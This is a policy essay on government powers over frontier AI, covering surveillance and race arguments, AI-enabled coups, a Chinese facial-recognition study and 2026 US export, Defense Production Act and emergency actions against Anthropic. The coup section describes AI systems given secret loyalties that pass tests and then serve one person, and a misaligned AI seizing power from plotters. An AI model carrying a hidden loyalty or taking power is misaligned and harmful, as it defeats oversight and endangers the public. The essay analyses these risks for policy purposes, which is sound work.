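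Because only a few companies train frontier AI models, governments may have the less drastic option of supervising those companies instead of watching everyone. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for biology, in which a few closely monitored firms would make DNA to order and individuals would not own the machines that make it. An AI developer that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet already works this way. Supervising companies is enough only until someone publishes the weights of an equally dangerous model. In his August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht expects that unless someone intervenes, today's frontier risks will eventually come from open models that run on consumer hardware.

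### The race to be first

Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, defends a different kind of state involvement. In October 2026 President Trump put him in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate federal policy on advanced AI and report on its risks within 120 days. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, according to the conservative news site Townhall (2026), which took the remarks from the Wall Street Journal. He argued that falling behind would increase the risks from America's adversaries, and that being first would make it easier to deal with them.

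This argument has some merit, because if a hostile government had much better hacking models than anyone else, defenders could not use comparable models to find their own weaknesses first. A lead can also give a country time to be careful. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to extend its lead over China so that it has more time to manage the risks and more influence in negotiations.

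A lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it to work on safety. A developer nine months ahead could test a model for six months and still release it three months before its rival. If officials treat every month of delay as a danger, that testing will not happen, however long the lead. If both governments believe that coming second is the worst outcome, both have a reason to hurry, which is the race Bostrom describes. Clayton's claim may be right about a particular rival at a particular time, but establishing that would require comparing the danger of losing the lead with the danger of rushing. An outsider would struggle to check the claim, because Clayton includes "unidentified" risks.

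The race argument, too, supports only some stronger powers. It supports protecting weights from theft and keeping technology from rivals, but it counts against delaying an American release. Officials who use it to justify export controls should also weigh it when they want to delay a model at home.

Bostrom says his argument favours the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority of people strongly oppose, such as destroying a city. It does not support punishing a developer for a political opinion. He adds that stronger policing at home could worsen conflict between states. Because he deliberately leaves out most of the arguments against surveillance and global governance, he does not conclude whether the world should have more of either.

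### How AI could help a few people seize power

The coup argument starts from the ways in which ordinary people can frustrate a ruler:

1. Rulers have needed many people to cooperate with them, and those people could refuse.
2. AI can replace those people.
3. Stronger state powers would put the most capable AI under the control of a few officials.
4. Such powers therefore create an AI risk of their own.

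A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to process the paperwork and technicians to keep systems running. Any of them may refuse or warn someone. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, each of whom independently has a 95% chance of cooperating. The chance that all of them cooperate is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the plot needs only ten officers, the chance rises to about 60%.

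Real people do not decide independently. Once a coup seems to be succeeding, waverers join it. Governments have also forced people to cooperate, and Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on conscription, taxation and propaganda. The need for cooperation has therefore been an unreliable protection. But the coup argument requires only that this protection has sometimes worked, and that losing it would let some coups succeed that would otherwise have failed.

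In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three mechanisms by which advanced AI could remove this protection:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. A human soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd out of conscience or fear of a later trial. An AI system that its makers have trained to obey one commander has no such reason to refuse.
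- Someone inside an AI project could give a system a secret loyalty. The system would behave normally in tests and in everyday use, then help that person when the opportunity came. Armed forces might buy military robots, check them and deploy them without discovering whom they really served. If AI systems help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
- A small group could have exclusive access to very capable AI. It could then use the equivalent of a huge expert staff for hacking, designing weapons, planning and persuasion, while its opponents had nothing comparable. If AI also speeds up AI research, a short lead could quickly become a long one.

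In an interview, Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson described three routes to power. Plotters could turn an existing army against the government, or a private group could build its own AI-controlled force. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle checks and balances through a series of steps that might each look lawful, such as searching for damaging information about judges, replacing uncooperative officials and identifying the organisers of protests.

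One objection is that the mechanisms depend on AI that can do most of the work people do in an army or a ministry. AI cannot do this yet, and a government that relied on today's models would have to put up with their mistakes. But a ruler may only need to replace the people most likely to refuse orders, or watch them so closely that they dare not refuse.

An AI system might also refuse to help. Developers can train models to reject requests to break constitutional limits, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to adopt and enforce such rules. A model that refused illegal orders from anyone could even be a better safeguard than a soldier who might obey out of fear. But a government with the power to order changes to a model in secret might be able to remove this safeguard, which is one reason it matters what such an order may contain.

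The AI could also turn against the plotters. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that plotters would make it easier for a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from theirs, to take power for itself. They would have to trust the AI to use force, and could not easily bring in other people to supervise it. This risk gives a sensible plotter a reason to hesitate, but a plot that failed this way would still endanger everyone else, because it would end in loss of control over the AI.

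The premise about stronger state powers is more open to dispute. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about the heads of AI companies as well as politicians and generals. A company with no outside supervision could give its AI systems secret loyalties that nobody would find, and only a state would be strong enough to stop a private army. Weakening the government could therefore make a coup by company heads more likely. But officials already command soldiers and police, so they would have less to build than a company before attempting a coup, and they can classify what they are doing.

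Whether state powers concentrate control depends on what they let officials do. An official with sole access to an unreleased model can use it, but an inspector does not gain the use of a model just by testing it for secret loyalties. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore recommends more government oversight of AI projects, as well as rules for the government's own use of AI, access for several independent groups and more than one supplier for critical systems.

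### Facial recognition and protest in China

There is some evidence that AI already helps a government control its population. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese local governments' use of facial recognition, which identifies people from camera images. They combined reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats from 2014 to 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts, including 28,023 that police and other public-security bodies had signed with facial-recognition companies. They compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter.

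Local police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore predicted local unrest from weather records and from whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather in the street, but it doesn't itself give the police a reason to buy facial recognition. The predicted unrest had a larger effect on purchases, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

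Finding out whether the technology reduced unrest was harder. Police buy more of it in places where people protest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that usually brings people out had a weaker effect where the police already owned more of the technology. Leaving out the terms that matter less here, they estimated

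unrest = 0.92 × *W* − 0.23 × *W* × *A*

where *W* is how far the weather favours unrest and *A* is how much facial recognition the police have bought in the past. Both are in standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with an average amount of the technology, *A* is 0, and a one-unit increase in *W* raises unrest by 0.92 units. Where *A* is 1, the same weather raises it by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69 units, which is a quarter less.

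The estimate's margin of error ranges from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together had a larger effect, cutting the influence of the weather by at least half, while cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

The researchers found no comparable effect from AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, which suggests that the result is not simply due to better-run prefectures buying more AI. Past unrest did not explain the result either, and accounting for police hiring hardly changed it. Since nobody assigned the technology at random, other forms of repression that grew at the same time could still explain part of the result.

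The finding most relevant to the coup argument may be that police departments were hiring significantly fewer people a year after buying facial recognition. A larger share of the new recruits also worked at desks instead of on patrol. AI seems to have replaced some of the people whose cooperation the government had needed, although the departments still employed many such people.

The purchases also helped the suppliers. Within two years of its first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products (a 49% increase), many of them for commercial customers. It was also three times as likely to begin exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, but they do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

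The study cannot show what the same technology would do in a democracy. All the prefectures are under one ruling party, so the data cannot be used to compare places with and without free elections or independent courts. Voters might remove a government that used facial recognition against protesters, and a judge might forbid its use. But an elected government might find the technology just as useful and face little resistance. The study also covers a government keeping control with the tools of the 2010s, which is very different from a small group using advanced AI to seize a state.

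### Where the two arguments conflict

The two arguments are mostly compatible. AI might give terrorists dangerous abilities, developers might be careless, and a president might still misuse the power to stop them. Both arguments also assume that a few people with very capable AI could do enormous damage.

They conflict over an unstated assumption on which the protection argument depends, that officials will remain answerable to people who can refuse, overrule or remove them, even after the officials control the most capable AI. If officials do remain answerable, stronger state powers put a dangerous technology under safer control. If AI lets officials govern without needing those people, the same powers may only change who poses the danger. The trade-off thesis has a similar weakness because it assumes a government that aims at everyone's welfare.

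Bostrom's own account gives a reason to doubt the assumption. The "diverse motivations" he describes include those of states and officials as well as terrorists, and he warns that a world government would be a single point of failure if the wrong group captured it. He also mentions that although the Soviet state had kept its nuclear weapons out of terrorists' hands, the plotters in the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 at one point held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases.

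Democracies have more protection than the Soviet Union did, and nobody has shown that AI would overcome it. But outsiders can judge that protection only if they know what officials can do. As of October 2026, the Trump administration had still not published its framework for frontier models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

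The conflict is sharpest over powers that give a few officials exclusive use of a model. In an order of 2 June 2026, Trump asked developers to let the government use certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models the order covers. The government has a good reason to want early access, because it can repair critical systems before attackers learn of their flaws. Thirty days of voluntary access also leaves officials little time to plan a coup. That risk would be more worrying if the period got longer, the models became more capable, or fewer people knew what officials were doing with them.

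Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI even if critics object, and wants security measures that distribute some of the power. Fist and colleagues likewise say that policy should avoid creating a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

In the two made-up calculations above, ten developers who can each release a dangerous model are a greater risk than one, because a single bad decision is enough. But a hundred officers who must all agree to a coup are a smaller risk than ten, because a single refusal can stop it. A state could therefore limit how many people can release the most dangerous models and require several independent people to approve any use of its own powers. Bostrom's proposal for surveillance that needs several bodies' permission follows the same logic, as does the advice in *AI-Enabled Coups*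 to share access among independent groups. However, every extra person who has to approve an action can delay it, and Bostrom's blogger might leave the government only a few hours to respond.

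## Old security laws applied to AI companies

US officials have so far controlled frontier developers mainly with laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Export controls developed around weapons, machines and software that a seller sends to a buyer. The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president give orders to factories. Procurement laws on supply-chain risk target saboteurs who might tamper with equipment the government buys. In 2026 the government used or threatened to use all three against Anthropic.

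### The export order of June 2026

Exporters normally check a published list to see whether a product needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular product or customer. Lawyers call this an "is-informed letter". It takes effect without a public rule, and other companies may never see it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent such a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 12 June. According to Bloomberg, which obtained a copy, Anthropic would need a licence to provide Mythos or Fable "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply, but he set no end date and did not say why the restriction was necessary.

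The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, and late that evening it disabled both models for everyone, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Its other models stayed available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Lutnick's order therefore cut Americans off from the two models, although it did not require Anthropic to do so. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that disabling the models for everyone may also have served a political purpose.

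Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in its analysis on Mondaq. The 2018 export-control statute authorises the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis. But that rule applies to particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner.

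Anthropic had few ways to appeal. The 2018 statute exempts export controls from the usual judicial review, and appeals under the export regulations go to a senior official in the same department. Courts can still consider whether officials went beyond the statute. Legion LegalTech, the Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued partly on that ground.

### Competing accounts of the trigger

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that many of the explanations given for the order come from parties with an interest in the outcome. Reddie writes that a researcher at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. Nobody seems to dispute that a warning reached the government, but people disagree about how serious it was.

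Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. After reviewing a report it believed was the basis for the order, it concluded that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. Hoefer adds that at least one security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research and denied that anyone had bypassed the safeguards.

A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's reaction to the warning, saying the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If Anthropic did dismiss a credible warning, officials had a reason to act even over a small flaw, because they could not rely on the company to fix the next one.

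Another report, which Hoefer describes as single-sourced, attributed the order partly to fears that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern with the company.

These accounts call for different remedies: repairing a weak safeguard, cutting off a foreign intruder's access, or perhaps supervising an uncooperative company more closely. Because Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, outsiders could not tell which problem he was trying to solve, or whether a ban on all foreigners was a sensible way to solve it.

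Hoefer identifies a deeper disagreement about when a government should restrict a model. Officials could ask whether the model gives an adversary something it cannot get elsewhere, since restricting one model achieves little if attackers can switch to another. Anthropic's defence relies on this test, and a group of cybersecurity experts who asked the government to reverse the order seem to have had it in mind too.

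Alternatively, officials could restrict any model that has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss this test too easily. Nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may act too late. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so the test could cover almost the whole industry. Hoefer expects agencies to be drawn to it because it is easier to apply, since officials don't have to know what every other model can do.

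An independent tester with the report could check Anthropic's claim about rival models by trying the same tasks on GPT-5.5 and seeing whether it performed as well. The reported Chinese intrusion would be harder to check because the evidence is probably secret.

### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos. He lifted the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Fable, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

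Lutnick ended the remaining restrictions in a letter of 30 June to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. The letter said a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW, citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other conditions, to look for security risks and address them. Lutnick said on X that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

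The government can argue that the order worked, because it got commitments from Anthropic and gave the models back within 18 days. But Lutnick did not explain which safeguards had been missing on 12 June or how good they had to be by 30 June, so another company preparing a similar model could not tell whether it would face the same order.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, which usually stay in the United States, but the June order treated their access as an export. Export law already covers some transfers that never cross a border. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled blueprints to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to China. The question is whether letting someone use a model is like showing them the blueprints.

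Mayer Brown gives two reasons to doubt that BIS already has power over remote access to controlled items. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS advised companies that giving foreigners remote access to software is not an export unless they also receive technology or source code. Congress has also been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS that power. The bill would seem unnecessary if BIS already had it.

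Neither point is conclusive. An agency can change its interpretation of a law, and legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. Officials could reasonably argue that a foreign hacking unit that can use a model gets much of the benefit of owning it. Still, giving a customer access to a model differs in an important way from showing a colleague a blueprint, because a developer can cut off access at any time, but an engineer can't take back what the colleague learned.

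The answer matters to companies other than Anthropic. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading of the order, any business that sells AI services online might need licences for its foreign customers, or even for foreign staff who maintain its systems. On a narrower reading, BIS wants to control only models that can produce cyberattacks. The January 2025 rule that preceded the order was narrower in that it covered model weights but not the models themselves, and the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

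### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the president could direct private industry for national defence, but it has since become a much more general tool. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), from the Cato Institute, criticises presidents of both parties for using it to subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider definition of defence. On 22 October 2026, for example, President Trump invoked part of the Act to support oil production (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). His supporters could answer that the war with Iran had made fuel supplies a real security problem.

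Two parts of the Act matter most for AI, and they give the government very different powers. Title VII lets the government gather information. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that required AI companies to report on their training of powerful models, their safety test results and their handling of model weights. Companies had to report this work but could continue it. President Trump later revoked the order.

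Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and threatened to use the Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's contract terms by that Friday. In an article excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*, law professor Alan Rozenshtein judged that Hegseth probably had Title I in mind and called this "an enormous escalation" from Biden's use of Title VII.

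Rozenshtein argues that the legality of such an order would depend on what it demanded:

- The Pentagon might want the same Claude model without the contract terms that restrict its use. Lawyers could disagree about whether this would be an order for an existing product or for something Anthropic had never offered.
- It might want Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused certain requests. Rozenshtein considers this the more extreme possibility, since the company would have to make a different model.

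Biden's order makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But even if the Act lets the government make a company answer questions about its product, it does not necessarily let the government make the company rebuild it.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets out the findings the president must make before using Title I. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and the government must be unable to meet its needs in another way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Steel could easily meet this test during a shortage. It is less clear that Claude could, because the Pentagon could buy models from other developers, and supplying another customer does not use up a model the way building a tank uses up steel. Officials could answer that computing power is limited and that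 no other model was as good for a particular task. They would have to argue this to use Title I, whereas Lutnick did not have to in his June letter.

A company that receives a priority order can ask the Commerce Department for an exception and appeal if the department refuses, but it normally has to keep complying in the meantime. For a factory, this may mean a few late deliveries to other customers, but an AI developer that had to remove a safeguard could not undo any harm its model did before the appeal succeeded.

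The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended it to 11 December in a stopgap spending law (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). President Trump signed the law on 2 September (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). In early December Congress was still negotiating the next stopgap (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026), so the compulsory powers could lapse within days or continue under another short extension.

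Congress extended the Defense Production Act's expiration date in a single sentence of a bill that also dealt with grain inspection and passport fees. This was a weak use of a sunset clause, because Congress could have used the deadline to ask whether Title I should apply to AI. Congress had used the same method in November 2025, when it extended the Act only to January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

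A more thorough bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend most of the Defense Production Act to 2031 and allow the president to use the Title I power only for a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public-health emergency. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026. Under the bill, Hegseth's threat would have required a presidential declaration. How much this would protect a company depends on how easily a president can declare an emergency.

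### The Pentagon contract and the supply-chain label

Hegseth's threat came out of a disagreement over two limits in Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, which prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to make all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use." Anthropic refused to give up the limits, which Rozenshtein says it had maintained since it began selling to the military.

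There is a good argument for the Pentagon's clause. Congress and the courts decide what soldiers may lawfully do, and commanders answer to elected officials, while nobody elected Anthropic. If every supplier added its own conditions, officers might have to study a contract during an operation, or find that a company objected to a lawful order. Hegseth's policy also applied to all AI suppliers, so Anthropic was asking for an exception.

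Anthropic argues that "lawful" may not mean much where lawmakers have hardly acted. Rozenshtein points out that Congress has not set substantive rules for military AI, and thinks Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance. A supplier may also know better than its customer where its product is unreliable. And the Pentagon was threatening compulsion to change terms it had accepted.

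Both sides can agree with Rozenshtein that Congress should settle this. The Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic without using any security power, as customers often do when they dislike a supplier's terms. Instead, after the talks failed, it labelled the company an unacceptable supply-chain risk in March. Such a label does more damage than a cancelled contract because the government can also tell other contractors to keep the supplier's products out of their work.

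Two procurement laws allow this sort of exclusion. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. The Defense Secretary must find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress. If the secretary decides to keep the reasons secret, the law restricts the supplier's ability to challenge the decision in court. Section 4713 of title 41, which Congress passed in 2018, covers tampering by anyone. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond, though officials can postpone this in an urgent case. The supplier can also challenge the decision in a federal appeals court.

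These laws fit a foreign manufacturer that might hide a listening device in a router better than they fit Anthropic, which had stated its limits openly in a contract. The Pentagon's concern makes more sense if it feared that the company would change or withdraw a model that soldiers depended on. A developer can alter a model's behaviour in an update, and users may not notice until the model fails. But a contract could require advance notice of updates, and the Pentagon could keep a second supplier, so officials would need to explain why these less intrusive measures were not enough.

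The label also seems hard to reconcile with Hegseth's February threat to compel Anthropic to supply a product because national defence required it. Weeks later, his department treated the company as too dangerous to buy from. The two positions are consistent if he thought Claude would be valuable once the restrictions that made it dangerous were removed, but then the danger came from the contract terms rather than from sabotage. Anthropic sued, and two courts have since tested the government's security claim.

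### Voluntary commitments

Officials have also influenced developers without issuing legal orders. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government early access to some models. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model to a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. It called the limit a "short-term step" while the two sides worked out a repeatable process for future releases. The government had cut off a competitor's models two weeks earlier, so it is difficult to know how free OpenAI felt to refuse.

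On 29 September Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document. The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Each signatory agreed to:

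- monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent them from hacking into systems unintentionally;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- have an independent outside evaluator check it too;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the results.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no common auditor or single testing method. For now, each company can choose an evaluator and a test that suit it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the message to companies partly as "police yourselves". That may be too dismissive, since an outside evaluator who reports to the board could find problems that managers would prefer to ignore. The signatories also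 agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which lawmakers could later adopt.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report, so its findings should appear by about 1 February 2027. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the Force would rely mainly on industry to manage risk. The Force will also review how companies and agencies report hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the government's response under existing authorities. The administration is therefore looking first at how it can use current law.

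Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, has argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harm from AI. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he compared AI to aviation, where he said the country had promoted both the industry and safety. But aircraft makers know which published safety standards they have to meet before they can sell a plane, while AI developers have no equivalent for a model that worries the Commerce Department.

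Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and one of the Force's vice chairs, was more threatening. In an October interview, he vowed to use export controls and other executive tools on uncooperative AI companies, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Some pressure of this kind is normal, because companies often accept voluntary standards to avoid something worse. It is more troubling when nobody has defined cooperation. A developer might reasonably fear that refusing a contract term or criticising a policy would count against it when it next needed an export licence. It also could not appeal against a warning made in an interview.

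### Discretion and the need for speed

Critics say that these powers give officials discretion without rules. That is not equally true of all of them.

| | Export-control letter | Defense Production Act, Title I | Supply-chain exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials can do | Require a licence before foreigners receive or use a product | Make a company accept federal contracts and give them priority | Keep a supplier out of sensitive contracts |
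| What they must believe | In the June case, that the technology was essential to security and might reach foreign military intelligence | That the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence | That someone might sabotage or subvert a system |
| Reasons | Lutnick gave Anthropic none | The president must make specific findings | Officials must make a written finding and tell Congress |
| Appeal | To the same department, or to a court if officials exceeded the statute | To the Commerce Department, usually while complying | To a federal court, with some restrictions |

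The criticism is strongest for the export letter, since Lutnick could stop a product used by a huge number of people without telling its maker why. It is weaker for the other two, where Congress has at least specified what officials must find, although officials may interpret those requirements too broadly.

The usual reply is that the government has to act before it can be certain. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer calls the government's case persuasive. If officials believed foreigners could use a bypass to obtain dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to suspend access first and argue about the technical details later.

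Discretion also made the order easier to end. Lutnick could restore access to Fable by letter as soon as he was satisfied, whereas repealing a formal rule might have taken longer. A developer might well prefer a mistaken order that lasts 18 days to a carefully drafted rule that lasts for years.

Lutnick acted on 12 June without a public consultation because the matter was urgent. Urgency does not explain why he gave Anthropic no written reasons over the next two weeks, while its engineers were meeting officials to discuss the problem. He could have given the company his reasons privately without teaching attackers anything. The public also still had no standard after the models returned, when the emergency was over and speed was no longer a reason for the omission.

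Officials could also have prepared such a standard in advance. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, already tests frontier models before release under agreements with the major developers. Hoefer argues that the government has the means to assess models but has never published which test results would lead to which restrictions. A published threshold would let officials act faster, because they would not have to invent their reasons during a crisis.

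A threshold would not cover every risk, since developers might train a model to score just below it and existing tests might not detect a new danger. The government would still need some power to respond to unexpected dangers. But BIS can publish a new control quickly by placing an item in a temporary category for technologies not yet on its main list. Mayer Brown suggests using this category once officials know which features of a model concern them, so that every developer can see the same limit.

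Without published limits, companies will have to infer the rules from earlier cases. Hoefer warns that decisions in individual cases can gradually add up to a system of regulation that nobody designed, and the June order may already have started one. If the Legion LegalTech case ends without a ruling because the government has lifted the order, no court will have decided whether access to a model is an export, and officials could send the same letter to another developer.

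## Emergency powers and how they end

An emergency power is authority that becomes available, or grows, once an official declares an emergency. The DPA Modernization Act would largely confine the Title I power to declared emergencies, but a president can declare a national emergency with just a signature. In the worked example above, a power worth having for three years could do more harm than good if it lasted for 20. Whether an emergency power ends in time depends mostly on who has to act to end it.

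### How a national emergency works

President Ford signed the National Emergencies Act in 1976. It sets out a procedure and leaves the powers to other laws, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains. An emergency goes through these steps:

1. The president signs a declaration and publishes it. The Act does not define an emergency, so the president decides what counts as one.
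2. The declaration unlocks powers that Congress has written into other statutes, and the president must name the ones to be used. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, has identified more than 130 of them. Most need little more than the president's signature, according to Healy, in *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers*. They cover communications networks, bank accounts and transport, among much else.
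3. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Congress does not have to vote, and the president can renew as often as he likes.
4. The president can end the emergency at any time. Congress can end it by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

The 1976 Act originally let the two houses of Congress end an emergency by a vote that did not go to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a different law, that Congress cannot use votes of this kind to change the law. Congress then had to amend the Act, and ending an emergency now takes a resolution that the president can veto. Overriding the veto requires two-thirds of each house, so if everyone votes, 34 senators are enough to keep the emergency going.

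In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the southern border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the two-thirds required. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023 with votes from both parties. President Biden had opposed the resolution, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies*, but he signed it.

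The United States had 51 national emergencies in force on 5 November 2026, according to a Brennan Center count cited in EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). President Carter declared the oldest on 14 November 1979, during the hostage crisis in Iran, and it has run for 47 years. Most of these emergencies exist to freeze the assets of particular foreigners, such as drug traffickers or members of a hostile government, so the total is less alarming than it looks.

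But presidents are declaring more emergencies. They averaged about seven per four-year term from 1981 to January 2025, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* reported that Trump had declared eight within the first year of his second term. The reasons have changed as well. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein 2025) finds that declarations outside economic sanctions used to be rare and to follow sudden events, such as the attacks of September 2001 or Hurricane Katrina. When Trump declared the border emergency in 2019, illegal crossings were near a 40-year low and Congress had repeatedly refused him money for a wall. "I didn't need to do this," he said. Nothing in the Act had stopped earlier presidents from doing the same, so the limit was only a custom, which a president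 could ignore.

### The economic powers law and the tariff ruling

Most emergency declarations invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. After declaring that an "unusual and extraordinary threat" comes wholly or largely from abroad, a president can use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit transactions in which foreign countries or foreign nationals have an interest. A president could forbid an AI developer to serve customers in a certain country, for example, but the law would be poorly suited to stopping Americans from using an American model.

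IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok. An AI developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too. The government would reply that working attack code has little in common with books or films.

The IEEPA emergency that President Obama declared over foreign hacking in April 2015 already has a link to AI. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) records that President Biden's October 2023 order on AI amended it. Biden's order also told officials to propose rules that would make cloud-computing companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 but renewed the hacking emergency in March 2026.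 A president who wanted to restrict foreigners' use of AI for hacking could therefore try to do it under the 2015 emergency.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Trump had used the law to tax imports from almost every country. The statute lets a president "regulate" importation, but it never mentions tariffs, and no earlier president had used it to impose them. Chief Justice John Roberts also stressed that Trump was claiming the power to set any tariff rate on any product for any length of time.

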